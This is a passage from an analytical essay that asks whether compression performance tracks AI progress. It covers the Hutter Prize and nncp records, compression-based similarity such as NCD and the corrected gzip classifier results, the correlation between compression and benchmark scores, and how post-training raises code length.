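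Multiplying the odds is correct only if the two models have independent evidence. If both use the same clue, the mixture will be overconfident. The program therefore adjusts each model's weight after every bit, according to how much that model helped. *The Hutter Prize* (Fraser, 2026) compares the result to a simple neural network.

Much of the progress since 2019 has been specific to the contest. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, whose *fx2-cmix* holds the record, changed the order of the Wikipedia articles and the way the program transforms Wikipedia's formatting. They also added some basic language processing, such as reducing words to their stems. Putting similar articles together helps because the program adapts as it goes, so compressing one article about a French village helps it compress another.

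The version history of cmix, a related program by Knoll, shows how narrow such gains are. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* lists its results on enwik9 and on enwik8, which is the first tenth of the same text. Version 19 adopted article sorting and other changes from two prize entries. Its enwik9 archive shrank by 3.7%, from 115.71 to 111.47 MB, but its enwik8 archive shrank by only 345 bytes. A program that had become better at English in general would have improved noticeably on both. By comparison, the 2016 version that added an LSTM, a type of neural network then common in language research, reduced the enwik9 archive by only 1.0%.

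Faster code also helps, because it lets a program run more models within the time limit. Mahoney describes Saurabh Kumar's winning entry of 2023 as a speed optimisation of earlier programs. *cmix-obias*, a more recent entry, combines 15 optimisations that make it 76% faster, and uses the time saved to run a larger neural component. So entrants can break compression records without anything that most people would call progress in AI.

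Fraser doubts that the winners are more intelligent in any useful sense. Nobody knows whether they are learning grammar, meaning or just formatting, and a deep model of meaning takes up more bytes than it saves. The contest's organisers argue the opposite in their FAQ, using a Wikipedia passage with twelve words missing, but the passage also illustrates Fraser's doubt. Simple pattern matching is enough to guess "HTML" and "XML", because those words appear earlier in the passage, while filling in "two" requires counting the items in a list that follows. If pattern matching can predict most of the bits in an encyclopedia, as it can "HTML", a program can get most of the available savings without learning to count.

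### What happened without the hardware limits

Mahoney's benchmark ranks programs on the same gigabyte and also counts the decompressor's size, but it has no prize money and no limits on time, memory or GPUs. The programmer Fabrice Bellard entered nncp, a neural network that trains on the file during compression, so its learned parameters don't count toward the total.

| Date | Hutter Prize record | nncp, no hardware limits |
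|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | 116.67 MB | 125.79 MB |
| June 2021 | 115.35 MB | 108.58 MB |
| October 2023 | 114.16 MB | 107.26 MB |
| September 2024 | 110.79 MB | 107.26 MB |

In two years, nncp's total fell by 13.7% while the prize record fell by 1.1%. Bellard had replaced an LSTM with a transformer, which he then enlarged and tuned. By June 2021, nncp had a smaller total than the program that would win the prize in 2024. nncp took about 59 hours, not much more than the contest allows, but it ran on a graphics card with more than 10,000 cores.

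This is the best evidence from the contests that a compression score can follow real progress in AI, but it came too late to give advance warning of that progress. Bellard's first transformer version appeared in January 2021, after transformers in 2017 and GPT-3 in mid-2020. AI researchers had already developed the method for other purposes.

Progress then slowed again. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a transformer with 163 million parameters that took second place in September 2026 with 105.39 MB. That is only 2.9% below nncp's total of June 2021, after five years in which chatbots came into general use. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs and about a week to compress or decompress the file.

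### Charging for knowledge

Faster hardware closes only a small part of the gap between the contest and modern language models. In the experiment by Delétang and colleagues, Chinchilla compressed the same gigabyte to about 83 MB, not counting the size of the model. This is about 28 MB below the prize record, whereas nncp is only 3.5 MB below it. Chinchilla may have seen some of these articles in training, but most of the difference probably comes from what it learned from other text. The contest counts the bytes needed to store that knowledge toward the total size.

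Gwern Branwen, in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, calculates how much text a larger model must compress to make up for its added size. A model that is 1 TB larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text would need to compress 800 TB, because the extra terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. On the contest's single gigabyte, it would shorten the archive by 1.25 MB but lengthen the decompressor by a million megabytes.

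No decompressor larger than the current record of 110.8 MB can win, even if it predicts every character perfectly. At one byte per parameter, this limit rules out even the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

He included a little outside knowledge anyway. Tufazip starts from a pretrained model of 34 million parameters, compressed to 4.33 MB, or about one bit per parameter. The program copies its two pretrained layers into twelve, which then learn from the file separately. So the size rule allows pretraining, but the pretrained weights help only if they save more space in compressing one gigabyte of text than they take up.

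### The case for the limits

The organisers have considered most of these objections. To keep the test text out of a huge network's training data, they would prefer to train the network during compression, as Bellard did, or to use a larger body of text.

They limit computing power partly out of fairness. For one of the most successful early contestants, the nearest computer with even half a gigabyte of memory was a 20-minute bicycle ride away. They exclude GPUs because these chips favour methods that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, which could discourage people from trying other methods. They also want to reward new algorithms rather than large budgets, and they believe algorithmic advances "can be achieved and measured in 100 hours as well as in 10'000 hours".

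These are good reasons for running a prize this way. But the claim about 100 hours is doubtful, because the transformer was an algorithmic advance that took the lead only on a benchmark that allowed GPUs. The FAQ itself says that large transformers compress very well but are too slow for the contest.

The limits are a much bigger problem if the contest is meant to serve as a warning sign. A generally intelligent system that needs a terabyte of parameters and a warehouse of GPUs would matter just as much as one that fits on a laptop, but the contest can't give warning of systems it excludes. Gwern also finds that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years, beyond providing two convenient test files. The winners therefore seem unlikely to be early versions of methods that the large labs will adopt later.

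### Predicting text that doesn't exist yet

Gwern proposes preventing cheating by testing models on future text instead of penalising their size. Contestants would submit a finished model, and the organisers would test it on edits to Wikipedia over the following month or year. The model could be any size, as long as it ran within a fixed computing budget, because it could not have memorised text written after it was submitted. Predicting edits would also require some idea of which topics will grow and which facts will go out of date.

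Each contestant would also receive the current champion's predictions, piece by piece, alongside the real text. A contestant that copied them would tie with the champion, so the score would be the number of bits saved beyond what the champion saves.

This would be a much better warning sign than the current contest, because the strongest models could enter. Comparing years would still be tricky, because some months are harder to predict than others, and if language models write more of Wikipedia, it may become easier for other language models to predict even if they are no more capable. The organisers could correct for much of this by running past winners on the new text. The fixed budget would also hide any ability that appears only when a model has a lot of time to work on a problem.

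### AI agents as contestants

Activity around the contests rose sharply in 2026. *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* (Bowery, 2026) describes a tool that the Hutter Prize's judges are testing, partly to cope with a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries. On Mahoney's benchmark, nncp's October 2023 total was still the best in March 2026. Tufazip beat it in September, and Downing says that by 21 November a dozen programs that combine neural networks with other methods could beat tufazip.

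Bowery doesn't say what caused the increase, but AI coding agents are a plausible explanation. In one project, ml-intern-explorers, language-model agents share a message board where they claim research directions and post results as they try to compress enwik8. If agents are producing the new records, AI progress is causing compression progress, and the records are a late and indirect sign of AI progress. Measuring directly how well agents do research would be more informative.

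A contest that OpenAI ran in spring 2026 shows more clearly what happens when agents take part. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, entrants had ten minutes on eight GPUs to train a model that fitted, together with its code, into 16 MB. The score was the model's prediction loss on web text that it was not supposed to have trained on. More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries, and the vast majority mentioned using coding agents. Many entries made small changes to the entries then in the lead.

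*Parameter Golf*, a blog account of the contest, reports a fall from 1.2244 to 1.0565 bits per byte, or 14%. The enwik8 record took eleven years to fall by a similar proportion, though from a more highly tuned starting point. The improved model wrote more coherent text than the original, but when asked to multiply 15 by 13, it gave no answer and kept repeating "1000". Someone who looked only at the fast drop in code length would have wrongly inferred progress toward general intelligence.

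Several of the most impressive scores were also wrong. Some claimed scores of between 0.8 and 1.0 bits per byte relied on probabilities that added up to more than 1. Another method checked the next token before predicting it. On the last day, a batch of apparent records came from a faulty script that had put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents into the training data. Most of the people affected had copied the script without knowing it was faulty.

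A working decompressor would have exposed the first two errors. Arithmetic coding can't divide an interval into slices that add up to more than the whole, and a decoder can't use a token it hasn't yet recovered. The Hutter Prize catches such mistakes automatically because it requires an exact copy of the file. Leaked test data is harder to catch, since a model that has memorised part of the test will still decompress it correctly. The only protections are to count the model's size as part of the compressed size or to test the model on text written after it was trained.

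## Do similarity measures built on compressors recognise meaning?

The compression contests score a program on one file at a time. A compressor can also compare two files, because files with something in common take up less space when compressed together than separately. Since about 2000, researchers have used this saving as a measure of similarity to group genomes, novels and news stories. If such a measure could group texts by what they mean, in any language or subject, it would test something closer to general intelligence than the compressed size of one encyclopedia does.

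### The ideal distance

*Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010; first published in 1998) defines the distance between two files as the length of the shortest program that turns either one into the other. In the paper's example, a photograph and its negative are close because a very short program can invert every pixel, although a pixel-by-pixel comparison would put them as far apart as possible. Apart from a small term, the distance between files x and y equals the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x), where K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y.

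This distance is universal. For any other measure of distance, such as one that compares the tempo of songs, the information distance between two files exceeds their distance on that measure by at most a fixed amount, which doesn't depend on the files. So if two files are close on any such measure, they are also close in information distance.

The other measure has to meet two main conditions. A computer must be able to approximate it, and at most about 2^d files can lie within distance d of any given file. The second condition helps explain why the theorem holds. If song y is within 50 bits of song x on the tempo measure, a program can list every file within 50 bits of x and pick out y by its place in the list. The list has at most about 2^50 entries, so stating y's place takes about 50 bits. The program also needs instructions for computing the tempo measure, and their length is the fixed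 amount.

The theorem behind what Bennett and colleagues call "the universal cognitive similarity metric" covers similarity of meaning if some program can measure it. But the fixed amount is then the length of that program, which may need to contain a great deal of knowledge about the world. As with Solomonoff's inequality, the guarantee is useless if the program is much longer than the texts.

Even the ideal distance counts differences in wording. Suppose each of the 20 words in a sentence has one equally good synonym. The sentence then has about a million versions with the same meaning, and it typically takes about 20 bits to specify which words to swap to turn one version into another.

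Information distance has a further problem with files of different lengths. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *The Similarity Metric*, give the example of two closely related bacteria, *E. coli*, with about 4.8 million base pairs of DNA, and *H. influenzae*, with about 1.9 million. The extra DNA alone puts them far apart, so *H. influenzae* ends up closer to unrelated species with short genomes. In 2004, Li and colleagues therefore divided by the complexity of the more complex file:

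NID(x,y) = E(x,y) / max{K(x), K(y)}

Here E(x,y) is the information distance between the two files. The result, the normalised information distance, ranges from about 0 for identical files to about 1 for files with nothing in common. Li and colleagues prove that it is universal among measures normalised in a similar way.

### From programs to file sizes

No program can compute this ideal, so Li and colleagues replaced Kolmogorov complexity with the output size of an ordinary compressor. If C(x) is the compressed size of x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of the two files joined end to end, the normalized compression distance is

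NCD(x,y) = [C(xy) − m] / M

where m is the smaller of C(x) and C(y), and M is the larger.

For example, suppose two files compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they compress to 150 bytes together, adding the larger file to the smaller one took only 50 extra bytes, so the distance is 50/120, or 0.42. If they compress to 215 bytes together, the distance is 115/120, or 0.96, and the compressor has found almost nothing that the files have in common.

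Cilibrasi and Vitanyi acknowledge in *Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words* that nobody can determine how far such an approximation is from the ideal. Researchers also dispute whether ordinary compressors estimate Kolmogorov complexity at all. The case for the practical version therefore has to come from experiments.

### Genomes, languages and music

In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitanyi computed the distance between every pair of files in a collection, then used a program to search for the tree that best fitted those distances. One collection held the mitochondrial DNA of 23 mammals and a carp. The distance from chimpanzee to human was 0.67, to cow 0.93 and to carp 0.95. The program had no built-in information about biology, but its tree agreed with the accepted grouping of the main orders of placental mammals.

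The same method did well on very different material:

- With the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 16 languages, it separated European, African and Native American languages.
- With 36 pieces of music, it put 10 of the 12 jazz pieces, 10 of the 12 rock pieces and 10 of the 12 classical pieces in the right part of the tree.
- With 30 handwritten fours, fives and sixes, it placed 28 correctly.
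- With a mixture of genes, excerpts from a novel, music files and computer programs, it grouped each kind together.

Until then, experts in each field had usually chosen which features to compare, such as tempo for music or the frequency of short sequences for DNA. A single formula that worked on both whale DNA and Debussy's music looked like a step towards the theorists' ideal of one method for every kind of data. General intelligence involves succeeding at unfamiliar tasks, so it was reasonable to see this as a hopeful sign.

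But people had already removed some of the differences between the pieces of music before the compressor compared them. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi deleted the information about instruments and tempo changes, and rewrote each note relative to the most common pitch in its track. They also warn that comparing texts by the same author in two different character encodings is "bound to fail". The change of encoding would hardly affect the ideal distance, though, because a short program can convert one encoding to the other.

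In an experiment with Russian novels, a compression-based similarity measure grouped the original texts perfectly by author but grouped English translations partly by translator. A novel's plot, characters and ideas survive translation much better than its exact wording, so the measure was probably relying mostly on wording.

Cilibrasi and Vitanyi explain that the method captures features the compressor analyses, such as frequencies, matches and repeats. They argue that some sophisticated features are combinations of these simple ones, and the music results support this. But they distinguish objects that contain their own content, such as a genome, from words like "red" and "home", which get their meaning from shared human knowledge. To compare such words, they replaced the compressor with counts of how many web pages Google found for each word. In effect, they concede that compressing the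 files themselves isn't enough to recover what these words mean.

### The gzip classifier

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) attracted wide attention with a much stronger claim about text. In *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*, they sorted texts by topic using gzip and a few lines of code. To label a new text, the program computes its compression distance to every labelled example, finds the K closest, and chooses the most common label among them. The method needs no training and has no parameters.

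Jiang and colleagues compared gzip with BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters that Google had trained on billions of words. According to *Less is More* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, gzip scored 93.7% on a set of English news stories, against 94.4% for BERT. It beat BERT on all five collections that differed from BERT's training text, including news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili.

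These figures were too high because of how the researchers scored ties. They used K = 2, and when the two closest examples had different labels, as they often do, the scoring code counted the answer as correct if either label was right. This in effect gave gzip two guesses to BERT's one. Ericsson (2023), in *Low-Resource Text Classification*, credits the blogger Ken Schutte with finding the problem. The gzip paper's lead author replied on the bazingagin site that the scores assumed "super lucky" guesses and were an upper bound.

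*Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (Opitz, 2023) recalculated the results and compared gzip with two methods that use only words. One measures the share of distinct words that two texts have in common, ignoring capitalisation and words of three letters or fewer. The other counts words and learns from the labelled examples how much weight to give each word for each topic. The table gives the percentage of texts classified correctly. The corrected gzip and shared-word results use only the closest example.

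| Method | English newsgroups | Kinyarwanda news | Swahili news | Average of seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, original scoring | 68.5% | 89.1% | 92.7% | 82.0% |
| gzip, corrected | 60.7% | 83.5% | 85.0% | 75.4% |
| Shared words | 61.9% | 84.5% | 84.1% | 76.5% |
| Trained word counts | 85.3% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| BERT | 86.8% | 83.8% | 89.7% | 88.1% |

If gzip instead keeps K = 2 and breaks ties at random, its average drops to 73.0%, against 74.4% for shared words.

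After the correction, gzip no longer beats BERT on the Kinyarwanda, Kirundi or Swahili news collections. Its win on a fourth, in Filipino, doesn't count, because the test texts appear to have been identical to the labelled examples. Opitz didn't retest the fifth, Chinese news in Roman letters.

With only five examples per topic, gzip still beat BERT on the Kinyarwanda news, by 34.0% to 24.0%, and narrowly on the Swahili news. But a classifier trained on word counts scored well above both, with 46.1% on the Kinyarwanda news and 63.9% on the Swahili news.

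Neither word-based method uses word order, so both treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as identical. Since both did at least as well as gzip, gzip's results are no evidence that it recognised anything beyond shared vocabulary. BERT's narrow lead over trained word counts also suggests that these tests require little understanding.

Opitz also tried a task where vocabulary is less informative, deciding whether tweets were positive or negative. Guessing would score 50%. With 1,000 examples of each kind, gzip reached 55.9%, shared words 59.7% and trained word counts 69.2%.

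### What gzip can match

When gzip finds a string that it has already processed, it replaces the repeat with a short reference that records how far back to go and how many characters to copy. *Less is More* uses three news items to illustrate how this helps. Two are about small flying robots from Japan, and the third is about the swimmer Michael Phelps winning a gold medal. Once gzip has processed one robot story, it can save space on "Japan", "flying" and "robot" in the other. It can also match "robot" inside "microrobot", which a comparison of whole words would miss.

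The match has to be exact, though. If one story uses "physician" and another uses "doctor", their shared meaning doesn't help gzip compress them. "The drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" have opposite meanings but share nearly all their characters. The swimming story and one of the robot stories also share the word "world", in "world record" and "the world's lightest".

The reference also can't point back more than 32 kilobytes. Suppose we join two identical articles of 40 kilobytes each. Every passage in the second copy has an exact match in the first, but the match is always 40 kilobytes back, too far to use, so the two articles will look almost unrelated. A compressor with a longer memory would fix this, but it would still treat "physician" and "doctor" as different strings.

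### Putting a language model in gzip's place

A defender of compression distance can reply that gzip is a poor compressor. According to the theory, a compressor that comes closer to Kolmogorov complexity should give a better measure of similarity. A language model compresses text far better than gzip and has learned that the words "doctor" and "physician" appear in similar contexts.

In *Less is More*, bz2, another ordinary compressor, compressed the English news stories more than gzip did (2.57 bits per character, compared with 3.38) but classified them less accurately. Across four compressors and three collections, better compression still correlated moderately with higher accuracy (about 0.6), though the accuracy scores used the generous treatment of ties.

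Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024), in *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, tested the reply directly. They used RWKV, a language model with 169 million parameters, to compute the compressed sizes in the same formula:

| Collection | gzip, compressed size | RWKV, compressed size (model not counted) | Accuracy of RWKV compared with gzip |
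|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news stories) | 78.5% | 24.8% | Better |
| 20News (newsgroup posts) | 59.3% | 20.4% | About equal |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia descriptions) | 82.4% | 24.8% | Worse |

RWKV compressed everything about three times as well as gzip, but this didn't reliably make it better at judging similarity. Two other small language models, GPT-2 and OPT, showed the same pattern, beating gzip on AG News and losing to it on DBpedia. Another compressor, lzma, made the short texts in both collections larger but still classified them about as well as gzip did.

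The models were small, and each trial used only 100 test texts. However, in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) cite their 2025 follow-up, which included the much newer Llama 3 and has "Better Compression yet Worse Accuracy" in its title. They conclude that distances computed with language models are unpredictable.

Their likely explanation is that joining two unrelated texts produces something unlike the text the models were trained on. It may also matter that a good language model relies less on the first text to predict the second. gzip saves space on "robot" only if the word has already appeared, while a language model may predict it fairly well after "tiny flying" even if it hasn't. The small compressed file then reflects what the model learned in training more than what the two texts share.

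If this is right, the problem may lie in how the formula combines two texts, and someone may find a better way. In the 2026 survey, accuracy on images of handwritten digits rose from 27% when the files were joined end to end to 85% when the images were added together pixel by pixel. The survey also found that better compression within a single program helped somewhat. Raising the compression level of zstandard, an ordinary compressor, improved accuracy in 82 of 110 configurations, though only by 1.6 percentage points on average.

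A similarity measure can also lose some of the generality that made the idea attractive when a language model replaces an ordinary compressor. In *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* (March 2026), Haddadi and Teahan tested the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on eight widely spoken languages. Ordinary compressors did considerably better, especially on languages other than English. Chinchilla's good results on images and speech suggest that larger models may lose less generality, but they don't show how well such a model would judge similarity.

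### Where compression distance works best

In the 2026 survey, ordinary compressors did best on malicious Android software. With ten examples per class, they classified 76.6% of programs correctly, compared with 54.0% for the best conventional method. With all the examples, the figures were 93.6% and 85.2%. On news stories, the compressors were slightly behind, with 90.6% against 92.7%. Malware authors often reuse code, so exact repetition is probably a good clue to which programs belong together.

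*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) describes another suitable task, distinguishing text written by language models from text written by people. A classifier trained on compression measures and statistics about word use and repetition relied heavily on the compression measures. They suit this task because the classifier needs to detect regularity in the wording. These applications are useful, but success at them is little evidence that a compressor recognises meaning.

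### Does the score add anything to the model?

If a language model with a better formula did group texts by meaning, the knowledge that "doctor" and "physician" are related would come from the model's training. We could look for that knowledge directly in the model, which represents each text internally as a long list of numbers. The distance between two such lists is another measure of similarity.

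Hurwitz and colleagues compared compression distance with internal representations from the same models. With GPT-2, compression distance classified texts better. With OPT, the internal representations did much better, although OPT compressed the texts about as well as GPT-2 did. So, depending on the model, compression distance can extract information that a simple comparison of internal representations misses.

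*Less is More* makes a similar comparison between gzip and Sentence-BERT, a model designed to represent whole sentences. The researchers scored both equally generously, so this comparison is fairer than the one with BERT. Sentence-BERT won on five of seven collections. Its largest lead was in sorting medical abstracts into 23 disease categories, where it scored 71.9% to gzip's 52.1%.

This leaves little reason to use compression distance as a warning sign. gzip's method has hardly changed since the 1990s, so its scores can't track progress in AI. Scores computed with language models can change as the models improve, but in the experiments so far they have gone up on some collections and down on others. Anyone who wants to know whether a current model can tell that two differently worded texts mean the same thing can ask it, using pairs chosen so that judging by shared words gives the wrong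 answer.

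## Do language models that compress better also score better on tests?

Developers routinely test language models with thousands of questions on subjects from school science to programming. If models with shorter code lengths also answer more of these questions correctly, code length is some evidence of ability. Several research groups have checked for this pattern by comparing finished models that were already public.

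### A nearly straight line

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 models on 12 benchmarks in three areas. For each area, they collected roughly 100 million characters of related text and measured each model's bits per character on it. The table gives the correlation between bits per character and average score. A correlation of −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a downward-sloping line, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

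| Area | Text to compress | Examples of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | TriviaQA (trivia), MMLU (exam questions) | −0.935 |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub | HumanEval, DS-1000 | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) | −0.953 |
| All three | All of the above | All of the above | −0.931 |

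Earlier studies had reported a link between compression and scores, but mostly among models from a single family, which share a tokenizer and training data. These 31 models came from many developers and had different tokenizers and training data. Overall, scores typically fell about 3 percentage points from the fitted line, and rewording a benchmark's prompts can shift a score by that much. The relation also held for individual benchmarks, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.95 on nine of them.

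Only the 19 general-purpose models took all the tests. Nine coding specialists took the coding tests and three mathematics specialists took the mathematics tests.

The correlation is stronger when the compressed text matches the skill being tested. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, it weakened to −0.62. Between knowledge scores and compression of Python code, it was −0.83. They also had models solve GSM8K problems by writing short programs, which takes both coding and mathematics. Those scores had a correlation of −0.73 with compression of code alone, −0.79 with compression of mathematics papers alone, and −0.93 with compression of the two together. A tester therefore has to know which skill to look for before choosing the text. This limits compression's use as a warning sign of general intelligence, because testers can't choose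 matching text for tasks that nobody has thought of.

Some of the correlation comes from how testers score benchmarks. In many multiple-choice tests, they calculate which option the model gives the highest probability instead of asking it for an answer, so the benchmark is itself partly a prediction test. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) shows the effect in models that researchers had shrunk to save memory. Better prediction had a correlation of 0.77 with accuracy on HellaSwag, where the score depends on the probability of a whole sentence ending, but only 0.20 on BoolQ, where it depends on a single token.

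Huang and colleagues scored MMLU by probability too. But GSM8K and HumanEval require a model to write out a solution, and the correlations there were still −0.92 and −0.90, so the scoring method can't explain the whole result. In *Ranking LLMs by compression*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) also found that models that compressed better scored better, though they tested only five models.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

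To avoid testing models on text they had memorised, Huang and colleagues used the newest text they could get, from June to October 2023.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 14 models compressed text from each of 83 months between 2017 and 2023. Meta's LLaMA and its successor Llama 2 compressed BBC news about equally well until early 2020, around the time LLaMA's training data ended. LLaMA compressed later news much less well, while Llama 2's performance held steady until its own training data ended in September 2022.

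Fresh text prevents memorisation but introduces a smaller bias. A model with more recent training data has an advantage on recent text even if it is no more capable. Newer models also tend to score higher on tests for other reasons, so release dates may account for part of the correlation.

Benchmark questions can also leak into a model's training data. To check for this, Huang and colleagues looked at the 20% of tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probabilities. Unfamiliar text nearly always contains some tokens that are hard to predict, so if even these have fairly high probabilities, the model has probably seen the question before. Alibaba's three Qwen models showed signs of having seen the practice questions for GSM8K and MATH, and even MATH's test questions, so Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics correlation. All three had generally scored higher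 than their compression predicted, so including them would probably have weakened the correlation.

The DeepSeek-Coder models also scored above the line on two coding benchmarks but showed nothing unusual on the check. Huang and colleagues suspect that the developer trained the models on private data resembling the tests, but nobody outside the company can confirm this. These cases suggest that code length is modestly useful for cross-checking suspiciously high benchmark scores.

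### A line or a curve?

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation. The paper attributed this to the tests, which models trained only to predict text often fail for trivial reasons, such as returning nothing or writing "todo" where the code should be. Some developers also mix practice questions into the training text, which inflates scores.

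Xuyang and colleagues used format annealing, a short round of extra training on the same 4,995 examples, to teach every model the expected answer format. On one benchmark, the small model StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers before this training and 1 after it. They also used a wider set of tests, in which models had to write, repair and explain code in several programming languages, and predict what it would do. They measured compression on GitHub projects created between May and November 2024.

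After these changes the relation was strong again, but curved. The logarithm of the score fell linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956. The typical error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line through the raw scores, though the two errors are on different scales. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that Huang and colleagues had seen only a short stretch at one end of this curve, where it looks straight.

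On this curve, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points, so extending a straight line from early scores gives forecasts that are too low. Suppose that saving 0.05 bits per character multiplies the score by 1.5. Three such savings would raise a model's score from 20% to 30%, then 45%, then 67.5%. Someone who drew a straight line through the first two scores would predict 40% and 50% for the last two, so they would warn of high scores too late.

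One more step would take the score to 101%, which is impossible, so the curve has to flatten at some point. Neither formula is reliable far beyond the models researchers fitted it to, and forecasting general intelligence requires extrapolating that far.

The exact shape of the relationship is also uncertain. Xuyang and colleagues chose a logarithmic curve after comparing the fit of different curves. The fit was clearly worse for individual types of task than for the combined score, and poor for the database language SQL. They acknowledge that the curve isn't accurate enough to calculate a model's coding ability from its code length.

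### Adjusting for computing cost

Larger models usually compress better, but they also cost more to run. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, propose a measure that takes both into account:

information capacity = (T − L + b) / log₂ N

T is the average size of a token's text in bits before compression, L is the average number of bits the model needs to encode a token, and N is the number of arithmetic operations it performs per token. The constant b is chosen so that small and large models in the same series get nearly the same value, and it is −24 for the main collection of text. For example, Qwen3-8B has T = 33.80, L = 2.87 and N of about 15.4 billion, which gives 6.93 / 33.85, or 0.205.

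Yuan and colleagues tested 56 open models on five collections of text: a mixture of sources, English PDFs, English web pages, Chinese web pages and computer code. As in the earlier study, information capacity correlated best with benchmark scores when the text and the benchmark covered similar material. Scores on MMLU, which is in English, correlated much more strongly with information capacity on English text than on Chinese text or code. The table compares three models on C-Eval, a set of questions from Chinese exams.

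| Model | C-Eval score | Information capacity of its series on Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.1 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 0.278 |

In coding, the Gemma 3 series had an information capacity of 0.039, and Gemma-3-12B scored 25.7 on the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Three competing models from series with capacities above 0.15 scored between 57.0 and 61.6. These comparisons involve only a few models, and the benchmark scores are the highest that the models' developers reported.

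A bigger problem is that the measure mostly reflects the tokenizer. Yuan and colleagues found that its correlation with T, the amount of text per token, was above 0.98. In their results on the mixed text, Llama-3.1-8B needs 2.82 bits for every 32.84 bits of text, compressing it to 8.6% of its original size. GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model, needs 3.03 bits for every 34.82, or 8.7%, and performs more operations per token. Llama is slightly better on both counts, yet its information capacity is much lower, at 0.178 to GLM's 0.229. This happens because the formula subtracts 24 bits from its numerator, so GLM's two extra bits of text per token count for far more than they should.

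This makes information capacity a poor way to rank models from different developers. Comparing versions of the same model is safer, because the tokenizer and the number of operations don't change.

### Post-training improves models but worsens their compression

After the text-prediction stage, developers use post-training to turn a base model into an assistant that follows instructions and reasons through problems. Yuan and colleagues found that this makes models worse at compressing ordinary text, and that the damage is greatest in the latest models, which go through more elaborate reinforcement learning. They had three versions of Seed-OSS-36B, a model from ByteDance:

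| Version | Information capacity |
|---|---|
| Base model, trained without example instructions | 0.17633 |
| Base model, trained with example instructions | 0.17628 |
| After post-training | 0.15995 |

Adding example instructions to the training text made almost no difference, but post-training lowered the figure by 9%. Everything else in the formula is the same, so code length must have risen from 2.61 to about 3.20 bits per token, or 22%. Going from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 1.7-billion-parameter one adds only 0.49 bits. Judged by code length alone, post-training would seem to do more harm than replacing the model with one an eighth of its size, even though it is meant to make the model more useful and generally does.

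This happens because predicting what people write and giving a good answer are different tasks. Suppose people continue a certain sentence in five equally common ways. The best predictor gives each a probability of 0.2 and needs 2.3 bits to encode whichever one occurs. An assistant only has to choose one good continuation. If it gives that one a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.025, it needs 0.15 bits when the chosen one occurs and 5.3 bits otherwise, for an average of 4.3 bits.

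Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found this kind of concentration in real models. They compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The versions trained this way predicted text worse on all nine collections tested, including transcripts of chats with assistants. When they continued their own writing, they gave their top choice an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Across 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60. The researchers suggest that these recurring phrases serve as an outline that helps the model keep a long answer coherent.

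After more training on the test collections, the assistants were still worse at prediction than base models given the same training. The loss of predictive skill therefore isn't easy to reverse, although the assistants may still contain the knowledge.

### Should we measure only base models?

Defenders of compression can reply that we should measure models before post-training. Huang and colleagues did this, arguing that assistants are no longer optimized to predict arbitrary text and that models acquire most of their intelligence during pretraining.

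Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) provide the best test of this reply in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 base models and assistants, of up to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks. They measured prediction only on text from 2025, after all the models had come out. They then compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

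For the models as released, the average τ between a ranking by prediction and a ranking by benchmark score was 0.48, which means that the two put about 74% of pairs in the same order. Averaging over all the texts and benchmarks raised it only to 0.55. (If the data followed a normal distribution, the overall correlation of −0.93 in the 2024 study would correspond to a τ of about 0.76.)

Zhang and colleagues then trained every model on the practice questions for each benchmark before testing it, so that all had the same preparation. Agreement rose to 0.74. How well base models predicted text before this extra training was a good guide to their scores after it, with a τ of 0.78, but for assistants τ was only 0.51.

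The reply is therefore right about potential. A base model's loss is a good guide to how well it will do relative to other base models after they have all had the same preparation. But developers prepare their models very differently. Two assistants built from the same base model have the same base score even if their abilities differ widely, so that score would not reflect a breakthrough in post-training.

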